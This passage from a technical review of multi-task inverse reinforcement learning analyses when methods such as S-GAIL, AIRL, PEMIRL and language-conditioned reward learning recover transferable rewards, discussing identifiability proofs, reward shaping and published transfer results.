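Kobayashi and colleagues support the method with two propositions. Let p(s,a,c) and q(s,a,c) be the expert's and the learner's discounted frequencies. Proposition 1 states that doing IRL and then reinforcement learning, with labels, amounts to choosing the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(q − p),

where H is the entropy and ψ* measures the mismatch in behaviour. The designer determines ψ* by choosing ψ, a penalty on candidate rewards. The proposition adds that the problem has a saddle point, a pair of policy and reward in which neither side can do better by changing alone. Proposition 2 states that the adversarial objectives above have the same solution. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that their method has "only one optimal solution".

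The uniqueness argument follows *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and relies on entropy being strictly concave in the frequencies q. A mixture of two different behaviours therefore has higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so the two cannot both be optimal, because their mixture would be better. Each q also corresponds to exactly one policy. The argument carries over to labelled tasks. However, the saddle point consists of a behaviour and a reward, and the GAIL proof shows only that the behaviour is unique.

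When ψ is constant, every shaped version of a reward that forms a saddle point with a policy also forms one with that same policy. A constant ψ penalises all rewards equally, so the reward affects the objective only through the difference between the learner's expected total reward and the expert's. Adding γE[Φ(s',c)] − Φ(s,c) to the reward changes both totals by the negative of the average of Φ over the starting states, so their difference does not change.

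The number of free values also matches. In the GAIL analysis, the rewards are the multipliers that enforce q = p, with one multiplier for each of the nk state-action pairs in a task. Any possible q already satisfies n equations, because the visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. So n of the nk constraints are redundant, which leaves n multipliers free. These are the same n numbers that Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues leaves undetermined.

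A designer can make the reward unique by choosing a different ψ. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, do this for the linear quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and a cost quadratic in the state and the control. They acknowledge that the expert's controller may be optimal for several costs, since, for example, doubling the weights on both state error and control effort leaves the best controller unchanged. They add a strongly convex penalty, which makes the saddle point unique. The penalty then determines which cost is recovered, so two researchers with different penalties could recover different costs from the same expert.

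In S-GAIL with β = 0, the form of the discriminator forces f to equal log π_E(a|s,c) in the states the expert visits. The claim of a single solution is therefore correct for the policy and for f, but f is only one of the rewards that explain the demonstrations and is usually not the expert's own reward.

### The grid and the robot arm

The first experiment used an 11 by 11 grid with some impassable "puddle" cells. Task 1 was to reach one corner and task 2 the opposite corner. For each task, Kobayashi and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations by an expert that started from random cells and always took a shortest path. They trained each model five times and counted how many of 40 trials ended at the right goal.

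S-GAIL performed best. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested an InfoGAIL variant that used the new discriminator shape and the coefficient β, but with an f(s,a) that did not take the label as input. This variant reached about 70% of the expert's performance. They suggest that it did this well because the label still enters through π(a|s,c), and because goals in opposite corners interfere little with each other. They may be right, but any fixed f(s,a) has the same soft-optimal policy under both labels, so the difference in behaviour between labels must have come from InfoGAIL's bonus for recognisable codes or from f still changing during training.

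Kobayashi and colleagues also plotted the learned value of every cell. For S-GAIL, the high values lay around the correct goal for each label, whereas plain InfoGAIL mixed up the two goals. They take this as evidence that S-GAIL recovered two independent rewards. The map is good evidence that the model separates the tasks, but weak evidence about the rewards, because the advantage alone can produce such a map. The value network learns from f − (1 − β) log π. If the learner has matched the expert and f = log π, this reduces to β log π, and the value of a cell is −β times the expected discounted entropy of the moves still to come. With β = 0.9 and the discount factor of 0.95 from the experiment, a cell from which the expert still faces ten even choices between two equally short moves has a value of −5.0. A cell next to the goal, with a single shortest move left, has a value of 0, so the map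 peaks at the goal even though f contains only action probabilities.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared S-GAIL with two separate single-task models, using five demonstrations per task. S-GAIL learned task 1 faster and better than the single-task model, although it processed only half as many demonstrations of that task during training. They credit the shared policy network, since both tasks have the same states, actions and dynamics. As with the low-rank method, sharing between tasks reduces the data needed but does not make the reward less ambiguous.

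The second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints and two targets, a red ball at the top right and a blue one at the bottom left. S-GAIL again had the highest success rate. In one trial the arm started near the red ball but went to the blue ball when given the label for blue, which shows that the policy followed its label.

Neither experiment trained a new agent on the learned reward, in the original dynamics or in changed ones. With a puddle added across the expert's route, a new learner trained on f = log π_E would have kept walking into it, like the learner in the earlier pit example. The work on state-only rewards includes transfer tests of this kind.

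### The same conditioning in later methods

Many later systems need only imitation, and the label works well for that. In *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors*, Huang, Xie and Li (2025) trained a four-legged robot to trot, pace, bound and pronk (jump off all four legs at once). The gaits blended into each other when the discriminator lacked the skill label, and when the policy lacked it, the robot still learned several gaits but could not switch between them on command. Their discriminator is trained to output 1 on expert motion and −1 on the robot's, so when the two match it outputs 0 and the imitation reward is 0.75 for every motion. Like GAIL's, this reward contains no information once training has succeeded, which does not matter if the goal is only to reproduce the gaits.

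*SkillX* (2026), a method for humanoid robots that play football, uses a separate discriminator for each skill, on the grounds that a shared one can give ambiguous guidance. With unrestricted networks, separate discriminators have the same optimum as a single discriminator that receives the label.

The ambiguity matters more when engineers want the reward itself. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues learn controllers for chemical reactors that run in several modes. They cite the guarantee that adversarial IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, but their learned reward also takes the control action as an input. Rawat and Rust point out that the guarantee also requires that the learned reward not depend on actions.

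Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the action in the reward and still make it transfer. They infer a sub-task label that can change within an episode, and give the discriminator

f = r(s,a,c) + γΦ(s',c') − Φ(s,c).

Φ is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving r free of it. On ten simulated robot tasks, Yoo and Seo's method succeeded 82% of the time, against 46% for the best baseline. On new scenarios that recombined familiar sub-tasks, it reached 98% against 72%. They attribute the second result partly to the policy chaining together skills it had already learned, so the figure does not isolate the reward's contribution.

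The formula alone does not separate r from Φ. Suppose the label stays fixed and each action leads deterministically to a next state T(s,a). For any function h, adding h(s,c) to Φ(s,c) and h(s,c) − γh(T(s,a),c) to r(s,a,c) leaves f unchanged at every step, so the discriminator fits equally well. A reward that receives the action can always include shaping terms in this way, because the state and action together determine the next state.

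Yoo and Seo constrain Φ with a further training term that ties it to empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence the next state. But empowerment, strictly defined, depends on the dynamics and not on what the expert wants. In the two-state example, both buttons work in both L and R, so empowerment is log 2 in each. If Φ equals empowerment, it is constant, and r is the advantage plus a constant. With that reward, the learner goes to the wrong state when the buttons are swapped.

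## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that receives the action as an input can always absorb shaping terms, so Fu and colleagues withhold the action from it. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the fixed shape of the discriminator and replaces the unrestricted f with

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g and h are two functions trained together, and s' is the observed next state. Ideally, g becomes the reward and h the value function, so that an engineer can discard h and train new policies on g.

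This form of f comes from the expert's advantage function. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action leads to a single next state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting g = r and h = V therefore gives exactly the f that an ideal discriminator reaches once the learner matches the expert. The method recovers r if no other choice of g and h gives the same f.

In the two-state example, the task 1 expert's advantage determines g and h up to a constant. The advantage is −0.474 for moving to R and −0.974 for moving to L, from either state. For a fixed starting state, the two values of f differ by 0.5(h(R) − h(L)). This must match the 0.5 gap between the advantages, so h(R) − h(L) is 1. Moving to R has the same advantage from L as from R, so g(L) − h(L) must equal g(R) − h(R), and g(R) − g(L) is therefore also 1. That is the true difference in reward, so g still works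 as a reward after the buttons are swapped.

### Disentangled rewards and linked states

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues gives conditions under which a single training environment is enough to learn a disentangled reward, meaning one with the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state, the learned reward must reproduce the expert's policy in the training environment, and that environment must satisfy a decomposability condition.

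The condition is that the environment is decomposable, meaning that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

To prove the theorem, let r be the true reward and r'(s) = r(s) + φ(s) the learned one. Both have the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment. A soft-optimal policy depends only on differences in Q between actions, so the two Q functions can differ only by some function d of the state:

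Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − d(s).

By the formula for the value of a state, V'(s) = V(s) − d(s). Writing out both Q functions gives

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[V(s')],

Q'(s,a) = r(s) + φ(s) + γE[V(s') − d(s')].

Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging leaves

φ(s) = γE[d(s')] − d(s).

This is ordinary shaping with potential d, with the added restriction that φ(s) does not depend on the action. The equation must hold for every action, so the average of d(s') must be the same whichever action the agent chooses. If each action leads to one definite state, d must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step, so linked states have equal d. If all states are linked, d is a constant, and so is φ = −(1 − γ)d. The learned reward then differs from the true one only by a constant, which changes no decision under any dynamics.

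Theorem C.1 applies the same reasoning to AIRL's two functions, g and h. If the environment is deterministic and decomposable, the true reward r depends only on the state, and f equals the advantage, then g equals r plus a constant and h equals the value function V plus a constant.

Conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state (Theorem 5.2). Fu and colleagues prove this with a three-state loop. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the only move from A or B is back to S. Returning from A gives a reward of 1, and returning from B gives −1. An equivalent reward gives the same amounts on departure from S, 1 for action a and −1 for action b. If the dynamics then change so that action a leads to B and action b leads to A, a learner with the second reward keeps choosing a and goes to B every time.

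The theorem as stated also covers rewards that take the next state as an input, but it is false for those rewards. The proof considers only rewards that depend on the state and action. Shaping computed from the state actually reached preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, so r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is disentangled but not state-only. f(s,s') should therefore transfer just as well as g alone if the new environment supplies the real next state.

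### Where linking fails

The loop from the proof of Theorem 5.2 is not decomposable. A and B are linked because they share the predecessor S, but the predecessors of S lead nowhere else, so S is linked to neither. Cao and colleagues show how a missing link like this allows the reward to change without affecting the expert's choice between A and B. Their method adds c to the reward in S and subtracts c/γ from the rewards in A and B. With γ = 0.9 and c = 9, each trip gains 9 in S and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the next state, so the changes cancel. If the new environment allows waiting in S, a learner trained on the altered reward will mostly stay there. If c is negative instead and the new environment connects A and B directly, the learner will move back and forth between them.

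If the expert had been able to wait in S during training, S would have been linked to A and B, and the problem would not have arisen. Fu and colleagues point out that adding a "stay" action everywhere is enough to satisfy the condition if the agent can get from every state to every other. *f-IRL* (2020), which later reused the condition and both theorems, calls the condition mild and notes that all its test environments satisfy it. That seems fair for robots moving around a room, but the condition fails when the state includes a clock. A state at step 5 and a state at step 6 can never share a predecessor, so each time step has its own free constant.

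*AIRL-S* (2025) uses adversarial IRL to train a step-by-step reward for reasoning by language models and reuses it with different search algorithms. Text generation is an extreme case because a partly written solution has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last step, so only alternative versions of the same next step are linked. If the reward depends only on the state, adding c to the reward for any unfinished text and subtracting c/γ from the reward for each of its one-step continuations does not change the discounted total for any complete solution. This does not affect a search that ranks complete solutions by their totals, but a search that discards unfinished solutions because of low scores so far could be acting on the arbitrary part of the reward.

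### Random outcomes

In the proof of Theorem 5.1, the step from equal averages to equal values of d needs deterministic dynamics. Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues don't define the role of the actions precisely, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. Their example is an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

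The same thing can happen even when the expert has choices. Suppose a lift has two buttons. The first takes the agent to floor A or floor B with equal probability, and the second takes it to floor C. All three floors are linked, but raising the reward of A by 5 and lowering that of B by 5 changes no decision, because the agent can only choose A and B as a pair. If the new building has a separate button for each floor, an agent using the learned reward may choose the wrong floor.

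Cao and colleagues replace linking with an exact condition. The demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step never depends on the action are constants. In deterministic environments, this condition is equivalent to linking. With random outcomes, the two are also equivalent if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. The lift does not meet this requirement, because it has only two actions for three outcomes.

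Even if the demonstrations identify the reward, AIRL may not recover it when transitions are random. Suppose each button in the two-state example works 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. This environment satisfies the condition of Cao and colleagues, and the task 1 expert now presses "right" 57% of the time. But f receives only the current and next states, so it must give the same score whether the agent pressed "right" and reached R or pressed "left" and slipped to R. For a learner that matches the expert, the best discriminator has g(R) − g(L) = 0.36, although the true difference is 1. A learner trained on this g would press "right" only 53% of the time, so training would not settle at the expert's behaviour either.

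Fu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments f is only a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The example suggests that more data would not average out the error, because the discriminator's objective is not linear in f. Replacing h(s') with its average over next states, given the button pressed, would solve the problem but would require a model of the dynamics.

### The wall and the ant

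Fu and colleagues first tested the state-only restriction on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where every action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1. The learned state-only reward matched the true one up to a constant, while a learned reward that also depended on the action included a shaping term. The exact condition holds for almost any such problem with random transition probabilities, since comparing the actions gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns. Fu and colleagues describe the method as maximum-entropy IRL and used soft value iteration, which works directly from the transition probabilities. The result is therefore probably better evidence about the restriction than about a discriminator trained on samples.

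In the second test, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it had to pass a wall on the left, and in the new maze it had to pass on the right. In the third, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment. The scores, measured by the true reward, are means over five runs:

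| What was transferred | Inputs to the reward | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory reward | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-trajectory reward | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the true one. With rewards that depended on the action, the new learner took the old route, which was now blocked. The ant trained with the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, whereas with the alternatives it did not move forward at all. Rawat and Rust rightly cite this as a dramatic demonstration of a portable reward, although the ant reached only 41% of the score that the same training algorithm achieved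 with the true reward.

The noisy whole-trajectory precursor by Finn and colleagues failed even with a state-only reward. It had also imitated poorly in the original environments, so it had learned little that could transfer. Removing the action from the reward helps only if the method can already fit the demonstrations.

Two details of the set-up may have contributed to the success. AIRL's g was linear in its inputs, which left it little room to absorb complicated shaping, while h was a neural network. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds of learning, because a reward fitted only to the current learner tends to lose the guidance it gave earlier ones, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward.

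### When the expert cares about actions

Experts often care about how they act as well as the outcome. A worker may avoid heavy lifting, and a polite driver signals before turning even if no one is behind. If two actions lead to the same next state, a state-only reward gives them the same Q-value, so a soft-optimal expert must choose them equally often. If the state records only the cars' positions and speeds, no state-only reward can explain a driver who signals 95% of the time.

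In that case, the test of Cao and colleagues would reveal the problem, because their equations for a state-only reward would have no solution. As a fallback, they suggest a least-squares solution, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. But the test can miss a preference between actions. In the two-state example, an expert who gets 0.25 for pressing "right" and 0.5 for being in R passes the test, because the log-odds are 0.5 in both states. The state-only reward then fits perfectly but predicts the wrong behaviour once somebody swaps the buttons.

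Adding the last action to the state lets the reward depend on that action, but here it replaces one problem with another. During training, an agent in R has always just pressed "right", and an agent in L has always just pressed "left". After the swap, an agent in R has just pressed "left", which is a state that never appears in the demonstrations.

Requiring a state-only reward can also make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2. On the unmodified ant, the drop was smaller, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3. The usual half-cheetah reward penalizes large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot do, and this may account for part of the gap.

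*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) criticises AIRL for needing state-only rewards and deterministic transitions. It proposes instead fixing a weighted average of the reward in each state, the same normalisation that Tran and colleagues use. This allows rewards to depend on actions and transitions to be random, but the researcher must know the right average. The state-only assumption has the advantage that demonstrations can sometimes refute it, because it places n(k − 1) equations on n unknown values, while they can never refute a normalisation.

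*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes a practical obstacle to using the state-only form, which requires the actual next state. It may be unavailable when the agent sees only part of the state, or when there are only recordings and no faithful simulator. The paper uses the state-action form instead, which avoids this requirement but gives up the guarantee.

### Later tests of transfer

Several groups later reported that AIRL transferred poorly, even after they replaced its original training algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses data more efficiently. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced the failures to that replacement. They repeated the maze and ant tests, added mazes with more walls and an ant with legs twice as long, and varied the algorithm separately in the original and new environments. Rewards learned with SAC transferred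 poorly, while those learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no built-in entropy bonus, transferred well. Transfer was best when PPO was used to learn the reward and SAC to train the new policy. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, which suggests that some of the ant's original shortfall came from how the new policy was trained.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to SAC's entropy bonus, which adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the policy and hence on the training dynamics. A simpler explanation may be that entropy is counted twice. AIRL's training signal already contains an entropy bonus at temperature 1, and SAC adds its own at temperature α, for a total of 1 + α. The learner is then noisier than the expert even when f is correct, and the discriminator distorts f to compensate, much as it does for the entropy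 coefficient in S-GAIL.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They replace linking with the condition that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions and I is the identity matrix. The proof of Theorem 5.1 depends on comparing actions, and averaging removes that comparison. The rank condition is not sufficient, because the loop of S, A and B satisfies it although its reward is not identified. It is not necessary either. In their example of an environment that fails the condition, a middle state leads to itself and to two states the agent can never leave. If three deterministic actions produce those moves, all the states are linked, and the result of Cao and colleagues shows that the reward is identified.

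Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that large random transition matrices satisfy the rank condition with high probability, and conclude that AIRL's design does not cause poor transfer. This conclusion does not follow, because the condition does not guarantee identification. The experiments are better evidence, and they show that the choice of training algorithm can prevent AIRL from recovering a reward that is recoverable in theory.

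A test on Arctic shipping routes also favours the state-only form. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards from the routes, froze them, and trained new agents to reach goals held out from training. The state-only g from standard AIRL gave the best transfer, with a score of 0.809. Agents trained on a nonlinear AIRL reward reached the goal in 59.1% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for a random policy. However, complete routes decoded from the nonlinear reward were 12 to 14 times too long, so reaching the goal did not show that the reward described how ships travel. The test changed the goals rather than the dynamics, so it bears only indirectly on Theorem 5.1.

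### Adding the task label

With labelled demonstrations, the natural extension gives the label to both functions:

f(s,s',c) = g(s,c) + γh(s',c) − h(s,c).

Both g and h need the task label, because the value function differs between tasks. In the two-state example, being in R is worth 1 more than being in L in task 1 and 1 less in task 2. If h did not receive the label, the difference in f between moving to R and moving to L would be the same in both tasks, so f could not represent the opposite preferences.

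When both functions receive the label, Theorem C.1 applies to each task separately. Then g(s,c) equals r(s,c) plus a constant b(c) if the dynamics are deterministic, all states are linked, and each task's reward depends only on the state. In the earlier case of ten states and 20 tasks, this reduces the free numbers from 200 to 20.

Treating the label as part of the state shows why these last 20 constants remain. The pair (s,c) can lead only to pairs with the same c, so two pairs with different labels never share a predecessor. The combined environment therefore splits into 20 groups of linked states, one per task, and each group has its own constant.

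## PEMIRL and language instructions: labels that are inferred or written in words

So far, every demonstration has had a correct label from a fixed list, but recordings of people at work rarely have one. Some come with an instruction in words, such as "take the cup to the bedroom". Many have no label at all, so a method has to infer which task the person was doing. Errors in the label then add to the ambiguity of the reward.

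### Inferring the label from one demonstration

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) present PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning) in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. The method learns from mixed, unlabelled demonstrations of related tasks, such as reaching different points in a maze. It is a form of meta-learning, which uses experience of many tasks to learn a new one quickly. According to *Generalize and Guide* (2026), meta-learning is the most common way to learn a reward from a few demonstrations.

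PEMIRL trains three networks together. An inference network q(m|τ) takes a whole demonstration τ and outputs a probability distribution over codes m, short lists of numbers that replace the task label. The other two networks, the reward and the policy, both take the code as input. For a new task, the inference network turns a single demonstration into a code, the code selects a reward, and a new policy learns from that reward by trial and error.

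The stated goal is for the learned reward, given the inferred code, to have the same optimal policies as the new task's true reward. Because this definition keeps the dynamics fixed, it requires only the loosest of the four levels of recovery, which is enough for imitation but not for the transfer experiments.

### How the code can drop out of the reward

Adding a code to AIRL does not guarantee that the reward will depend on the code. If the inference network gives every demonstration the same distribution of codes, the codes carry no information about the task, and the learner only has to match the pooled expert, as in InfoGAIL when the policy ignores its code.

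*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to games with very many agents. It states that without a further constraint, the learned reward becomes independent of the code. That seems too strong if the inference network already distinguishes the tasks, because a good discriminator would then detect a learner that behaves the same under every code. But the inference network has to be trained to distinguish them.

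PEMIRL does this with a mutual-information term. The mutual information between codes and trajectories is

I(m;τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)],

which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the code behind it. It is zero if behaviour ignores the code, and at most log 2 = 0.69 for two equally common tasks. Since p(m|τ) is unknown, Yu and colleagues substitute the inference network and maximise

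E[log q(m|τ)],

where τ is behaviour that is soft-optimal for the reward under code m. Training adjusts both the inference network and the reward to increase this quantity. InfoGAIL has a similar term, but there it acts on the policy. In PEMIRL it acts on the reward, so a reward that ignores the code scores badly. The term made a large difference in a maze with a moved barrier. New policies scored −14.13 when they trained on PEMIRL's reward and −39.24 when they trained on a reward learned without the term.

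The term also favours rewards that exaggerate the differences between tasks. In the two-state example, suppose that each demonstration is a single press and has the correct code. The task 1 expert presses "right" 62% of the time, but a learner that maximises the fit to the expert plus the mutual-information term, with equal weights, presses it 84% of the time. With the 0.1 multiplier that Yu and colleagues use for the term, the figure falls to 63.5%. Longer demonstrations also reduce the distortion, because their codes are easy to recognise without exaggeration.

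Inferred codes can still stop affecting the reward in much newer systems. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied reward models for chatbots that infer a hidden code for each user from the user's choices between pairs of responses. On a simple dataset about pets, the codes separated users with different tastes. On a more varied dataset, the users merged into one cluster, and the model reverted to a single reward for everybody. To check for this collapse, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. In a collapsed model, the code hardly changed. One could test PEMIRL similarly by checking whether demonstrations of opposite tasks produce different codes and different rewards.

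### Imitation and transfer with PEMIRL

Yu and colleagues first tested imitation in unchanged environments. After one demonstration of a test task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, a simulated ant had to walk forwards or backwards, and two robot arms had to sweep or push an object to a target. Meta-IL is an imitation method that uses an inferred code but learns no reward, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds InfoGAIL's discriminator to it. The scores are average returns over five runs:

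| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL without a code | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

PEMIRL clearly outperforms both imitation methods only on the sweeper. This is unsurprising, because imitation in the same environment does not require a good reward. AIRL without a code pools the tasks and does much worse everywhere.

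The second experiment changed the dynamics after the demonstration, using the moved barrier and disabled ant from the original AIRL tests. Here the reward made the difference:

| Method | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward, without a code | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.72 | −38.73 |
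| PEMIRL's policy, without retraining | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| Meta-IL's policy, without retraining | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The explanation depends on a detail in the appendix. The main text writes the reward as f(s,a,m), which includes the action and could therefore absorb shaping. The network that Yu and colleagues actually trained has the form

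f = r(s,m) + γh(s',m) − h(s,m),

which is AIRL's state-only form with a code added. The theorem for state-only rewards therefore applies to each code separately, and it can account for the transfer. The inferred code tells the new learner which goal to pursue, while leaving out the action keeps the old route out of the reward. Yu and colleagues did not test an action-dependent version of PEMIRL, so their experiments do not separate the two contributions.

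The maze is better evidence for generalisation than the ant because it has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. The ant has only two tasks, so a demonstration just has to select one of two directions. PEMIRL's maze score varies between experiments. In the appendix, it scored −10.58, −14.13 and −15.41 on the moved-barrier test with codes of one, three and five numbers. These scores are all worse than the −9.04 in the main comparison but far better than the −28.61 of the best imitation method. With slight random noise in the point's movements, PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL scored −30.58.

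### Renamed, wrong and coarse labels

PEMIRL's codes, like InfoGAIL's, have no fixed meaning. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) similarly proves that when each client's data mix several hidden tasks, permuting the tasks along with each client's mixing proportions leaves all the unlabelled data unchanged.

In PEMIRL the codes are also continuous, which makes the ambiguity larger. Any invertible transformation can be applied to the codes without changing behaviour, as long as the three networks are adjusted to match. The distance between two codes therefore does not measure how similar the tasks are, and a code halfway between two others may not represent a task halfway between theirs. The arbitrary constant in each task's reward becomes an arbitrary function of the code.

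This is harmless as long as a demonstration selects the reward, since the inference network and the reward use the same codes. It matters when someone wants to ask for a task by name, but a few labelled demonstrations can then supply the names. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hidden actions. Under its assumptions, they are identifiable up to one overall renaming, which a small amount of labelled data resolves.

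Wrong codes do more damage. Suppose each demonstration in the two-state example has five presses, and the observer assigns it to task 1 if most of them are "right" and to task 2 otherwise. This rule puts 28% of the demonstrations in the wrong group. If the same share were mislabelled at random, the result would be a milder form of the pooling error, with the best-fitting state-only reward putting R only 0.43 above L in task 1, instead of 1.

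Sorting demonstrations by behaviour biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Every demonstration in the "task 1" group has a majority of "right" presses, whichever expert produced it, so 71% of the presses in that group are "right" and the fitted difference between R and L is 1.79. Weighting each demonstration by the probability of each task, instead of assigning it to a single task, can avoid this bias if the model of the expert is correct.

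Labels can also be too coarse. Tran and colleagues compared their low-rank method with one that described 128 tasks using four clusters. In states absent from a task's recordings, the cluster method did as well as the low-rank method on the highway. In the four rooms and the recommender, its rewards had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.35 with the true rewards, less than half those of the low-rank method.

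Removing the task code altogether is even worse. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) combined inferred task codes with reusable skills. Without the task code, the method's score fell from 352.59 to 83.97 on a simulated kitchen, where the expert scored 400, and from 1,530.82 to 533.80 on an ant with several goals. These scores measure policies rather than rewards, but they show how much performance can drop when a learner averages over tasks.

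### Instructions in place of labels

A written instruction avoids the renaming problem because words have meanings outside the training data. It may also help a system generalise to new tasks. A system that has learned "go to the cup" and "move the pan to the kitchen" has some basis for interpreting "move the cup to the kitchen", but it would have none for interpreting a new index number.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained one reward network on many pairs of instructions and demonstrations. Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), maximises

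E_c E_τ[log p(τ | instruction for c)],

where the outer average runs over tasks c and the inner one over demonstrations of each task. As with a soft-optimal expert, trajectories with a higher total reward are more probable. Each update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the best policy for the current reward, and lowers it where the expert goes less often. Computing that best policy exactly requires the dynamics during training, but using the finished reward does not.

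The tasks took place in 76 simulated houses. Because their layouts differ, the reward function takes as input what the agent sees (four small images with the objects already identified) rather than the agent's position on a map. "Go to the cup" then refers to the same reward function in every house. The observer therefore gets demonstrations of the same reward under different dynamics, which labels in a single environment cannot provide.

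The instructions came from a fixed grammar, either "go to X" or "move X to Y", so the tests involve new combinations of familiar words and not the full variety of human speech. Of 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training, with ten demonstrations each. Another 236 used new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and 173 were in new houses. The main comparison gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

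| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the optimal policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL discriminator as reward | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL reward | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Network fitted to the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, the LC-RL reward did much better than the copied policy and somewhat better than the discriminator. But the comparison with the copied policy gave the reward an advantage, because an exact planner with full knowledge of the new house computed the best policy for each reward, while the copied policy acted there without planning or practice. The copied policy also did worse on the training tasks, so poor transfer explains only part of the gap.

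Fu, Korattikara and colleagues also replaced the planner with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard trial-and-error method. LC-RL's success rate in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, about the same as the copied policy's. Much of this drop is due to poor exploration, because a learner that moves at random almost never finds the goal. Even with the network fitted to the true reward, DQN succeeded only 9.2% of the time. Shaping the reward with the optimal value function, which requires knowing the dynamics, raised that figure to 57.5% but raised LC-RL's only to 14.9%.

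They suggest that the IRL reward contains small spurious variations. These do not affect the optimal policy if the reward at the goal is large enough, but they can mislead a learner that has not yet found the goal. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to train on.

On tasks that involved moving an object, the learned rewards also often wrongly rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Reaching the destination and putting the object down happen together in successful demonstrations, so the data probably contained little information to distinguish them.

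### When the instruction is ambiguous

One of the houses has two beds, so "move the cup to the bed" could refer to either one. If different people mean different beds, a method that treats the sentence as a complete label pools demonstrations of two different tasks. Collecting more demonstrations with the same sentence does not fix this.

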